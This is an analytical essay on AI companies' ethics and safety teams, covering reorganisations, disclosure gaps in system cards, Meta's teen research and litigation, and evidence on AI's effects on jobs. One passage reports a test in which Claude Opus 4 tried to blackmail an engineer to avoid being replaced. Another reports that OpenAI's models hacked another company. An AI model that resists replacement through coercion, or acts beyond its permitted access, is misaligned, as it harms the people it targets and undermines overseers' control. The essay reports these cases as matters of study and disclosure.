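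However, DeepMind already combined policy and safety under one manager. Tom Lue, a lawyer and vice-president there, oversees legal and public policy staff as well as teams for "frontier AI safety & governance", according to a short Stanford biography, *Tom Lue*. If the 90 staff already reported to someone like him, the move changed less than its critics fear. An executive in global affairs may also get Pichai's attention more easily than a research manager would. Google may have refused the transfers because granting them would have split up the team.

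The move was part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google. On 5 August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed its daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. "We have to accelerate all this work", Pichai told staff in a message published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Faster development would make it harder for responsibility staff to delay a launch, whichever part of Google they work in.

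### OpenAI loses its only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI in July 2026 without a public announcement, less than a year after becoming its head of AI ethics. She had worked on ethical model development, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. Rosner-Uddin and Criddle (2026) report in *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»*, the Arabic version of their article, that a source told the Financial Times she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. They also report that OpenAI had not yet replaced her. Ramesh (2026) says in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* that the company had no plans to replace her directly.

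波波夫 attributes Bakalar's departure to commercial pressure, but this is a guess, because Bakalar declined to comment. We therefore cannot conclude from her departure alone that OpenAI ignored her. But Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, both left within weeks of her, and losing three senior people so quickly weakens the work whatever their reasons.

OpenAI responded that ethics was not the responsibility of one person or team, because several research teams considered it as they built models. Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference while she still had the job, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI company should rely on a single person as its ethical centre. But while she was there, at least one employee was responsible for noticing problems that everyone else assumed a colleague was handling.

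The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July is mostly about what to call the change. According to Constantin's article for TNW, nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. A model that is fairly good at biology and fairly good at hacking might pass separate reviews of those skills and still be dangerous if it could break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found there. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, could notice this if she has people whose job is to look for it.

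### How much the closures prove

Anyone who judged the industry by its headlines would overestimate how many ethics teams disappear, because newspapers report when a company closes a team but rarely when one survives another year. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlived the company's ethics and society team, and Anthropic's societal impacts team became part of a larger institute.

Technology companies also reorganise their other teams. If a company has 1,000 product teams and 20 ethics teams, and breaks up or moves 30% of each every year, six ethics teams would be affected annually even if the company had no hostility to ethics. Newspapers would report those six and ignore the 300 product teams. To show that companies single out ethics teams, someone would have to compare the rate for ethics teams with the rate for other teams.

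Even if companies reorganise ethics teams no more often than other teams, reorganisation could harm ethics teams more. A payments team that gets a new manager still controls the payments software, but an ethics adviser often has no such control and relies on knowing which engineers will listen to her. A reorganisation can destroy that influence in a day. Ali and colleagues' interviews support this explanation, which would apply even if no manager wanted weaker ethics.

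### Products that reviewers changed

Reuters reported in 2021, in *Money, mimicry and mind control*, that Google's cloud business had refused to build a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion, it had concluded that the system could perpetuate racial and gender bias. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM had turned down a customer who wanted advanced facial recognition.

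These cases show that internal review can stop a product or a sale. But Reuters learned of them from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to mention their successes. Panels of executives and other leaders also made the final decisions, and refusing one bank or dropping one feature costs far less than delaying a flagship model by three months.

More recent delays are harder to credit to a particular team. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen its internal security. Safety staff may have argued for this, but OpenAI had also just admitted that its models had hacked another company, and Rosner-Uddin and Criddle report that the US government had restricted the release of powerful models. Any of these could explain the delay. According to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, Google releases products in stages around the world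 to leave time for safety work in different languages and regions, though it might also do so for commercial reasons.

The clearest recent account of a failed recommendation comes from Alexander Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind who was not on an ethics team. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his attempt to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He helped gather about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of AI, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says that nothing came of the proposal and that Google signed a deal without either limit. He then resigned.

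Turner gives one side of the story, and he tells readers to bear in mind that they can't check his account of private conversations. Google may have considered his proposal carefully and rejected it for reasons he never heard. It still matters that he never heard them, because if managers had to answer such proposals in writing, he would have known which of his arguments they disputed, and the company would have had a record of the decision. A right to a written answer would give employees less power than a veto, but managers would find it much easier to accept.

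Turner also thought that Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but would care a great deal about losing a few stars. If he is right, an ethics team's influence may depend heavily on whether a star engineer takes its side, which would make that influence fragile. Dean has since announced that he is leaving Google to start a company, so anyone there who relied on his support will have to find it elsewhere.

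### Beside the engineers or apart from them

An ethics researcher who works beside the engineers hears about a new feature while it is still a rough plan. She can suggest a change that takes an afternoon at that stage but might take a month if requested a week before launch. But she also eats lunch with the people whose work she criticises, and if her manager's bonus depends on the launch date, hers may too in practice. After a year she may share her colleagues' view of which risks are acceptable without noticing that she has changed her mind.

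A researcher in a separate division can disagree more freely, but she may know too little about a model to do so usefully. The engineers may send her a finished model and a deadline, and she'll have to take their word for how they built it. The dispute at Google is unusual because the move could take staff further from the engineers without making them independent, since their new division represents the company's interests to governments.

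Companies can reduce this conflict by separating where people work from who controls their careers. A researcher could sit with the Gemini engineers every day while someone outside the product division decides her pay and promotion. She could also have a written right to take a disagreement to the board. Her colleagues could still leave her out of meetings, so the company would also have to guarantee her access to models and documents.

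A large company can have both staff who work with the engineers and staff who work independently of them, as in Schuett's three lines of defence. A small start-up may be able to afford only one ethicist, and will often get more from one who works with the engineers, as long as an outsider sometimes checks her assumptions.

### Records that would settle the question

Money and staff would be the easiest things to compare. A company could publish how many people and how much computing its ethics teams have each year, next to the totals for the whole company. A team that grows from 50 people to 60 while the company doubles in size has become less important, even though the company's managers can truthfully say they are investing more in ethics. Outsiders could also easily check Leike's complaint about computing if OpenAI published how much it promised the Superalignment team and how much the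 team received.

To show who can overrule an ethics team, a company's organisation chart would need to name who sets the team's pay, who approves its papers and who can release a product over its objection. If the same executive does all three and also runs the product, the team has little protection. The chart would miss informal power, such as a friendship with the chief executive, so readers would also need to check what happened to the team's advice.

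In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithmic auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor whose client ignored one suggestion out of fifty would count towards that 80%, so the figure doesn't show how often clients ignore advice. The share of recommendations that managers accept can also mislead. Suppose an ethics team makes 40 in a year and managers accept 36, or 90%. If those 36 took a day each and the other four would each have delayed a launch by a month, the team has influence only when its advice causes little delay. The next year it may stop suggesting delays, and its acceptance rate would then rise to 100% even as its influence fell. A company should therefore record how much time and money each recommendation would take and how serious a harm it would prevent, as well as whether managers accepted it.

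Someone with access to such records could compare the year before Google's September 2026 move with the year after. If the 90 staff used to see a new Gemini model 60 days before release and now see it 15 days before, they have lost influence over it, whatever their formal position. The comparison could also cover how long managers took to approve the staff's papers, especially unfavourable ones. Faster development could shorten everyone's time with a model, so the comparison should include safety researchers who stayed in DeepMind. If their time fell from 60 days to 50, the move probably explains most of the difference between 50 and 15.

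Former employees could add what the records leave out, if companies released them from non-disclosure agreements for this purpose. An independent interviewer could ask everyone who left an ethics team in a given year why they left, including people who went for a better salary and have no complaint. Companies could publish much of the rest without revealing secrets. Microsoft, for example, already counts its reviews of sensitive uses and could also publish how many led to a change, a delay or a refusal.

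## Do companies report findings that count against them?

Even if an ethics team has plenty of staff and early access to new models, the public may never see its least welcome results. The best evidence on what developers publish comes from a study by Reuel and colleagues, which appeared in November 2025 and then at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. They collected 186 first-party reports, in which developers assessed their own systems when each model came out. Many were system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The researchers also gathered 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public rankings by third parties, and interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at for-profit companies.

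They gave each release report a score from 0 to 3 in seven categories. A report got 0 if it left the category out and 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X". It got 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand how the developer had tested the model and what the result meant. The standard was lower for energy and money, and a developer could get 1 just for naming its chips. When two people scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

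First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. The table shows how often developers said nothing. A "third-party result" is one outside source's evaluation of one model in one category.

| Category | Release reports that left it out | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
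| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (about 8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and no third party provided the missing information.

### What the scores can and cannot show

The two averages exaggerate the difference between companies and outsiders. A release report gets seven scores, including a zero for every category it omits. An academic paper on bias gets a score for bias only, and the researchers found it by searching for papers that report such evaluations. A company that described two kinds of test perfectly and skipped the other five would average 0.86, while an academic who described one test perfectly would get 3.

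Release reports averaged 0.70 on bias. The 61 that mentioned bias averaged about 2.1, compared with at least 2.8 for third parties. Roughly two-thirds of the gap between release reports and third parties therefore comes from developers that wrote nothing about bias, and the rest from developers that wrote too little.

The scale also measures detail rather than honesty. A company gets 1 for admitting that its model "can exhibit" bias, but 3 for carefully documenting a test that makes the model look good. The scores can't show whether a company completed a study and chose not to publish it. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on society as a whole, so a developer could withhold a study of unemployment and still get the top score in all seven categories.

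### Less detail over time

Reports on environmental costs averaged 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Part of this fall may come from newer companies with thin reports, but reports from some established companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, also became less detailed. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, then mentioned them only vaguely for its latest model in the study.

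Scores partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the average across all seven categories rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, although the score for environmental costs kept falling. Only eleven models came out that quarter, and four perfect scores for bias and seven zeros would also average 1.09. The improvement may depend on which companies happened to release a model that summer. The researchers stopped collecting reports in October 2025, too early to see whether the improvement lasted.

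Companies publish some information long after they release a model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after release, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took six to eighteen months to appear. These later reports tended to be more thorough than the ones at release, but a hospital that had to choose a model in the first month would not have had them.

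### What developers said about their motives

One interviewee at a for-profit company said bias got reasonable attention but, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others described practical obstacles, including a shortage of researchers and the time it takes to design a good test.

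The first interviewee also said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps people adopt the product, affects business figures or is legally required. If that is typical, much of what companies don't report is missing because they never ran the tests, not because they hid the results. An academic similarly said that companies attend to toxic language because it can embarrass them and is already part of their risk management. A chatbot that works slightly worse for speakers of Yoruba is less likely to embarrass a company, because the problem can't be captured in a screenshot and shared as an insult to a customer can.

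These accounts deserve some caution because the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and the person who spoke about the environment was describing companies in general. But an employee seems to have little to gain by inventing an anonymous remark about playing down bias.

### The economists who left OpenAI

OpenAI's economists study jobs, one of the society-level subjects that Reuel and colleagues left out. In late 2025 four people told WIRED anonymously that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two members of the economics team leaving. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of WIRED's report.

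One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Cunningham, who now works on evaluations at METR, declined to comment.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded the team's work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading company in AI, should also "build the solutions". This is a sensible request for a company that can change its products, but it could delay bad news, because an economist who finds that junior accountants are losing their jobs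 to AI may have no solution to offer.

Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Google's responsibility staff now face a similar conflict. Chatterji's reporting line doesn't show that Lehane blocked anything, and unwelcome papers can go unpublished without anyone planning to suppress them. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that people there reviewed its publications "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. If six departments must approve a paper and each independently approves 90%, only about 53% of papers will get through. If the reviewers are also a little stricter with bad news, the published research will look more favorable to the company than the research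 as a whole.

Friedlander and the critics could both be right, since a team can publish more papers overall but fewer with unwelcome findings. The critics told WIRED that OpenAI preferred positive findings, such as its report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't show whether the time saved lets employees go home early or means their employers need fewer of them.

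OpenAI has since published less favorable findings. Its economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. OpenAI would not have released that estimate if it banned all bad economic news. However, the estimate concerns AI in general, so it doesn't put OpenAI at a particular disadvantage to its competitors, and the earlier criticism may have made the company more willing to publish it.

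OpenAI has also brought in three academic economists part-time and supports fourteen projects by researchers elsewhere. Those researchers have careers outside the company, so they have less to lose by reporting something it dislikes. Whether they can report it will depend on who controls the data and who approves the papers.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Much of what the public knows about Meta's research on young users came from leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. On one slide, researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta called the coverage selective. It said that for eleven of the twelve problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said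 it hurt. That was a fair point, and Meta could have made it before the leak by publishing the research.

The newspaper reports led a group of state attorneys general to investigate, and 29 states sued in 2023. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, also became a whistleblower before New Mexico filed a separate lawsuit, according to SFist's *Meta and Google Found Liable in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). New Mexico's investigators set up fake accounts in the names of children and recorded the adults who contacted them, so they did not have to rely on Meta's research. Meta's lawyers argued that the company had invested heavily in safety, although some dangerous people got past its filters.

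Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young woman and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A judge refused to overturn that verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). By August, the judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $942 million and change its products for young users there, according to KQED.

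Later that month, Meta reached the $17 billion settlement with 47 states, which equals about 8% of its 2025 revenue. The company agreed to put a hard cap on young people's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and strengthen age checks, the Associated Press reports. Other lawsuits have continued. At the end of October, Meta settled with another plaintiff during jury selection in Los Angeles, leaving Snap to face the trial alone, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

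The juries ruled on product design and consumer protection, not on whether Meta should have published its studies. A settlement can protect children sooner than a full trial would, but make less evidence public. The states' agreement, for example, ended a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

Court filings are a poor sample of a company's research, because the other side's lawyers pick the most damaging documents they can find. Some of these documents are not research, such as a message quoted by Common Dreams in which an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers". Others contain findings that parents could have used. Common Dreams also reproduces a campaign group's summary of a 2015 internal review that found four million children on Instagram, although the company does not allow users under 13. The filings show that Meta kept important findings private, but they don't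 show what share of its unwelcome findings it kept private or whether it treated welcome ones differently.

### What medicine learned about company research

Medical researchers have compared company studies with others on a much larger scale. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would.

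The difference was slightly larger for conclusions, at 1.34 times. Conclusions in industry studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to match the results as those in other studies. If 90 of every 100 other papers had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of every 100 industry papers would. A doctor who read only the conclusions would therefore get a more favorable impression than one who read the results.

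Company studies did as well as other studies on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checklists miss the source of the bias. Sponsors can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and describe the results (Medical Xpress, 2017). A drug maker might compare its new pill with a weak dose of a rival's, and an AI company might compare its new model only with its own last one. Either study could be careful and fully described, and would then score highly on a scale like Reuel and colleagues'.

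Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which could innocently explain part of the difference. The evidence is weakest on harm, the subject most relevant here. Four papers compared how often industry studies and other studies reported favourable results about side effects, but their combined estimate was so imprecise that industry studies could have done so much more often or much less often.

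Medicine responded partly by making companies declare their trials in advance. Since 2005 many leading journals have refused to publish trials that nobody registered at the start, and a US law of 2007 requires sponsors of many trials to post their results. A sponsor tells the registry what it is testing, on how many patients, and which outcome matters most. Before this, a company could leave a disappointing trial unpublished without any outsider knowing it existed. Some sponsors still post results late or never, but researchers can now count the overdue trials and name the companies responsible.

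Registration also makes it harder for a company to change its main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, such as sleep, appetite and mood, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a company that can choose its main outcome afterwards will often have something to advertise. If it registered mood as its main outcome and then advertises sleep, any reader can spot the switch. An AI company that runs ten bias tests and publishes only the best result has the same advantage, and at present readers usually can't tell how many tests it ran.

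Registering a study does not stop a company from designing it to favour its own product. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, notes that bias may persist in how sponsors design studies, choose subjects and analyse data. For example, a trial that compares a company's drug with too weak a dose of a rival's is just as misleading if the company registers it in advance.

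### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In 2021 Twitter used its own internal data to study the algorithm that chose which posts its users saw, and released the results. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left, and Twitter admitted it did not know why. Twitter published this finding about society even though the subject was certain to cause trouble. A year later Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed most of the ethics team that had worked on such questions.

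In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card reporting that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had attempted blackmail in a test. In the invented scenario, the model learned from company emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs of one version of the test. Newspapers around the world reported this, as Anthropic must have expected. But no customer had been harmed, and the finding also fits the company's argument that advanced AI is dangerous and needs careful developers.

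OpenAI has published figures on distressed users of ChatGPT, which come much closer to admitting a problem with a product on sale. It also disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked another company. The victim might have revealed the hack first, and a company that expects exposure has good reason to disclose the problem itself. Companies may therefore disclose problems most often when outsiders would probably find out anyway, which would leave long-term effects on users and workers among the least reported.

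These cases show that companies sometimes publish findings that count against them. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because they do not know how many damaging findings stayed private. A company that published three of its four damaging findings would look the same to outsiders as one that published three of forty.

### Telling missing methods from suppression

A company that publishes nothing about a harm may have no good way to measure it, may have chosen not to look, or may have looked and disliked the answer. Outside research helps rule out the first explanation. Third parties had produced 465 results on bias, mostly in good detail, although an academic told Reuel and colleagues that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. A company can run the existing tests and explain any faults in them. Outsiders, like the companies, had produced nothing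 on data labour, but they don't have the contractors' names, so their silence doesn't prove that a company with those names would find the work hard to assess.

Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 for reporting environmental costs, while Anthropic scored zero across nine releases. Anthropic may rent more of its computing and so know less about its electricity use, but it could still have named its chips, which would have been enough for a score of 1. Lack of a method is a much weaker excuse when a company stops reporting something it used to report, as several did with bias.

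Companies could clear up part of the uncertainty by answering a fixed list of questions in every system card. For each kind of harm, a company would state whether it had run a test, whether it had published the result, and if not, why. Reuel and colleagues found no report that openly said a developer had skipped an evaluation. An admission like "We did not test for this because we know of no reliable method" would take little effort, and academics who know of a method could reply.

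Only internal records could show suppression directly. Suppose an auditor finds that a company completed 40 studies of its products' effects and published 18 of the 20 with welcome results (90%) but only 6 of the 20 with unwelcome results (30%). The company might answer that the unwelcome studies were badly done, as Meta did about Project Mercury. The auditor could then remove the results and ask outside experts to grade the methods alone. If the experts rate both groups equally well, poor quality cannot explain the difference. If they rate most of the unwelcome studies as poor, the company has a good defence, though the auditor should still ask why it did those studies less carefully.

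The auditor should also look at studies that never began. Managers can reject proposals they expect to produce bad results, and publication rates wouldn't reveal this. At OpenAI, for example, the auditor could list every topic the company's economists proposed in 2025, with the date and reason for each decision. If managers approved studies of time savings within a week but left studies of job losses waiting for months, that would support Cunningham's complaint. If they treated both alike, Friedlander's account would be more convincing.

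## What company data can show about jobs and mental health

OpenAI's records show what people ask ChatGPT to do, but not what an accountant earns or which jobs a firm decided not to advertise. OpenAI's economists could therefore publish every study they proposed and still not know how many junior accountants have lost work to AI. To assess effects on mental health, they would also need medical records, which OpenAI lacks.

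### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

The Anthropic Economic Index estimates which tasks people do with Claude and which occupations those tasks belong to. It relies on O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. If a user asks Claude to tidy the prose in a report, the Index matches the conversation to a task that editors do, and so to the occupation of editor.

As with Clio, Claude does most of the reading. Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude a fixed list of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal use. The Index also separates automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input (such as "translate this document"), from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together.

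The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), draws on conversations sampled continuously instead of for one week at a time. About 35% of conversations in the chat products were personal on weekdays, and just under half were at weekends. People gave Claude much more freedom in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in the chat products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Work matched to better-paid occupations also used more computing. For example, marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors about $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks processed roughly 2.5 times as much text as those about editors' tasks.

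Those wages are typical for the matched occupation, not the users' own, and Anthropic says it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests. A finance director who asks for help with code, for example, adds to the figures for programmers. Anthropic's own survey suggests how far users' jobs can differ from the matched occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

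Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents were more pessimistic about others, and more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

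But about 30% of the survey's respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also missed people who do not use Claude, as did Anthropic's earlier interviews with nearly 81,000 users.

### The same records from three law firms

Anthropic's records could look the same for three law firms that start using Claude to draft contracts, even if their hiring differs for different reasons. The first firm stops hiring trainees because it no longer needs them. The second charges less for contracts, wins new clients and hires five trainees. The third had already stopped hiring because its property clients were short of money. Finding the effect on jobs would require the firms' hiring and pay records, and a comparison with similar firms that did not use AI.

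Without its rivals' data, Anthropic cannot tell whether a fall in Claude's customer service conversations means companies have gone back to employing people or switched to Gemini. Percentages can mislead even when nobody switches. If programming accounts for 300,000 of one million conversations one month and 400,000 of two million the next, its share falls from 30% to 20% even though programmers are using Claude more.

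Anthropic's economists accept that AI's impact will show up in employment and productivity statistics as much as in usage logs, and in 2026 they tried three ways of looking beyond the logs. In March, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used Claude's records to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then looked at what had happened to the people in them. According to TechInformed, they found no systematic rise in unemployment since ChatGPT's release, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. These findings can both be true because a graduate who takes a café job or goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed.

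Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) next studied their own employer. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, they report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that junior positions had become a smaller share of technical hiring. A smaller share need not mean fewer junior jobs at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but it could at most other employers, which are growing more slowly.

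For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Unlike payroll records, interviews can reveal why a manager left a post empty. But hiring rates in the United States have fallen since 2022 even in occupations with little exposure to AI, so without companies that do not use AI for comparison, nobody can say how much of the reduction would have happened anyway.

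### American payroll records

The best-known outside evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers, to follow the same group of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

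Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It reached 89%:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

The 19% figure mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, and does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Young workers already in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

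The Stanford economists also used the Anthropic Economic Index. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where Claude's users tend to automate tasks, not in those where they tend to work on tasks with Claude. This is a strong argument for sharing usage data, because neither Anthropic nor ADP could have found the pattern alone. Anthropic had no payroll records, and ADP did not know how people used Claude.

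Showing that AI caused the gap is harder. Interest rates rose in 2022, but allowing for occupations' sensitivity to them barely changes the result. Remote work explains a little of the gap. Education matters much more. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. The pandemic may have damaged students' education and employers noticed, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. The payroll records cannot show which explanation is right.

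The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the remaining 17 or so could be due to AI or something else.

Finally, ADP's data overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources agree closely on finance, information and professional services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about junior office jobs at large firms, but a poor estimate for the whole economy.

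Government records offer a partial check on company data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses records that match employees to employers. The data do not give occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because of reduced hiring. Tucker estimates that monetary policy, including interest rates, could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

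### Why studies in other countries disagree

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The Banque de France study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

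These results are consistent because departures fell along with hiring. If a firm of 100 people goes from losing and hiring 20 a year to losing and hiring 14, it still employs 100 people but hires six fewer each year. A study of total employment would find no change, while a study of hiring would find a 30% drop.

A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Findings on this subject can seem to conflict because economists emphasise different parts of the same decline. If youth hiring fell by 12% in exposed jobs and 9% in others, one economist might emphasise the three-point difference and another the nine points that AI probably did not cause.

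The Norwegian evidence is harder to reconcile with the American evidence. In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, compared with 15% in the European Union, so any effect should have appeared there early. Researchers tried three methods and found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Norwegian employers may use AI differently, or something besides AI may have caused much of the American gap. Comparing occupations cannot show which explanation is right, because it assumes that employers in exposed occupations have actually adopted AI.

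### Linking AI use to hiring

To test that assumption, researchers would need to know which employers use AI, when they started and what they use it for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not find this out because ADP had made its clients anonymous. AI companies hold much of this information about their business customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each give a statistics office a list of those customers, with each customer's start date and a monthly summary of the tasks it automated. The office could match the list to its own records of each employer's hiring, pay and staff ages, then let academics study the matched data without seeing any employer's name.

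Economists could then compare changes at each employer after it adopted AI with changes over the same period at similar employers that adopted it later. This comparison would be imperfect, because a firm may buy AI when it is already planning to grow or cut costs. It would help if an AI company offered free access to 1,000 small firms chosen by lot from 2,000 applicants, because the chosen firms and the rest should otherwise be similar.

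Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could give a misleading picture of AI's effect on total employment. If an accountancy firm with AI hires five people and takes so many clients from the firm next door that it dismisses eight, the comparison shows a 13-job difference in favour of the AI user, even though the town has lost three jobs. Economists would therefore also have to compare whole towns or industries, using statistics that no AI company collects.

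### A trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs such as affection or a wish for comfort in more than three million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of users accounted for a large share of them.

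The usage records could not show whether these users were getting lonelier, so the researchers also ran a randomised trial, described by Fang, Liu and colleagues in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Because they had agreed to take part, the researchers could connect their answers to their conversations.

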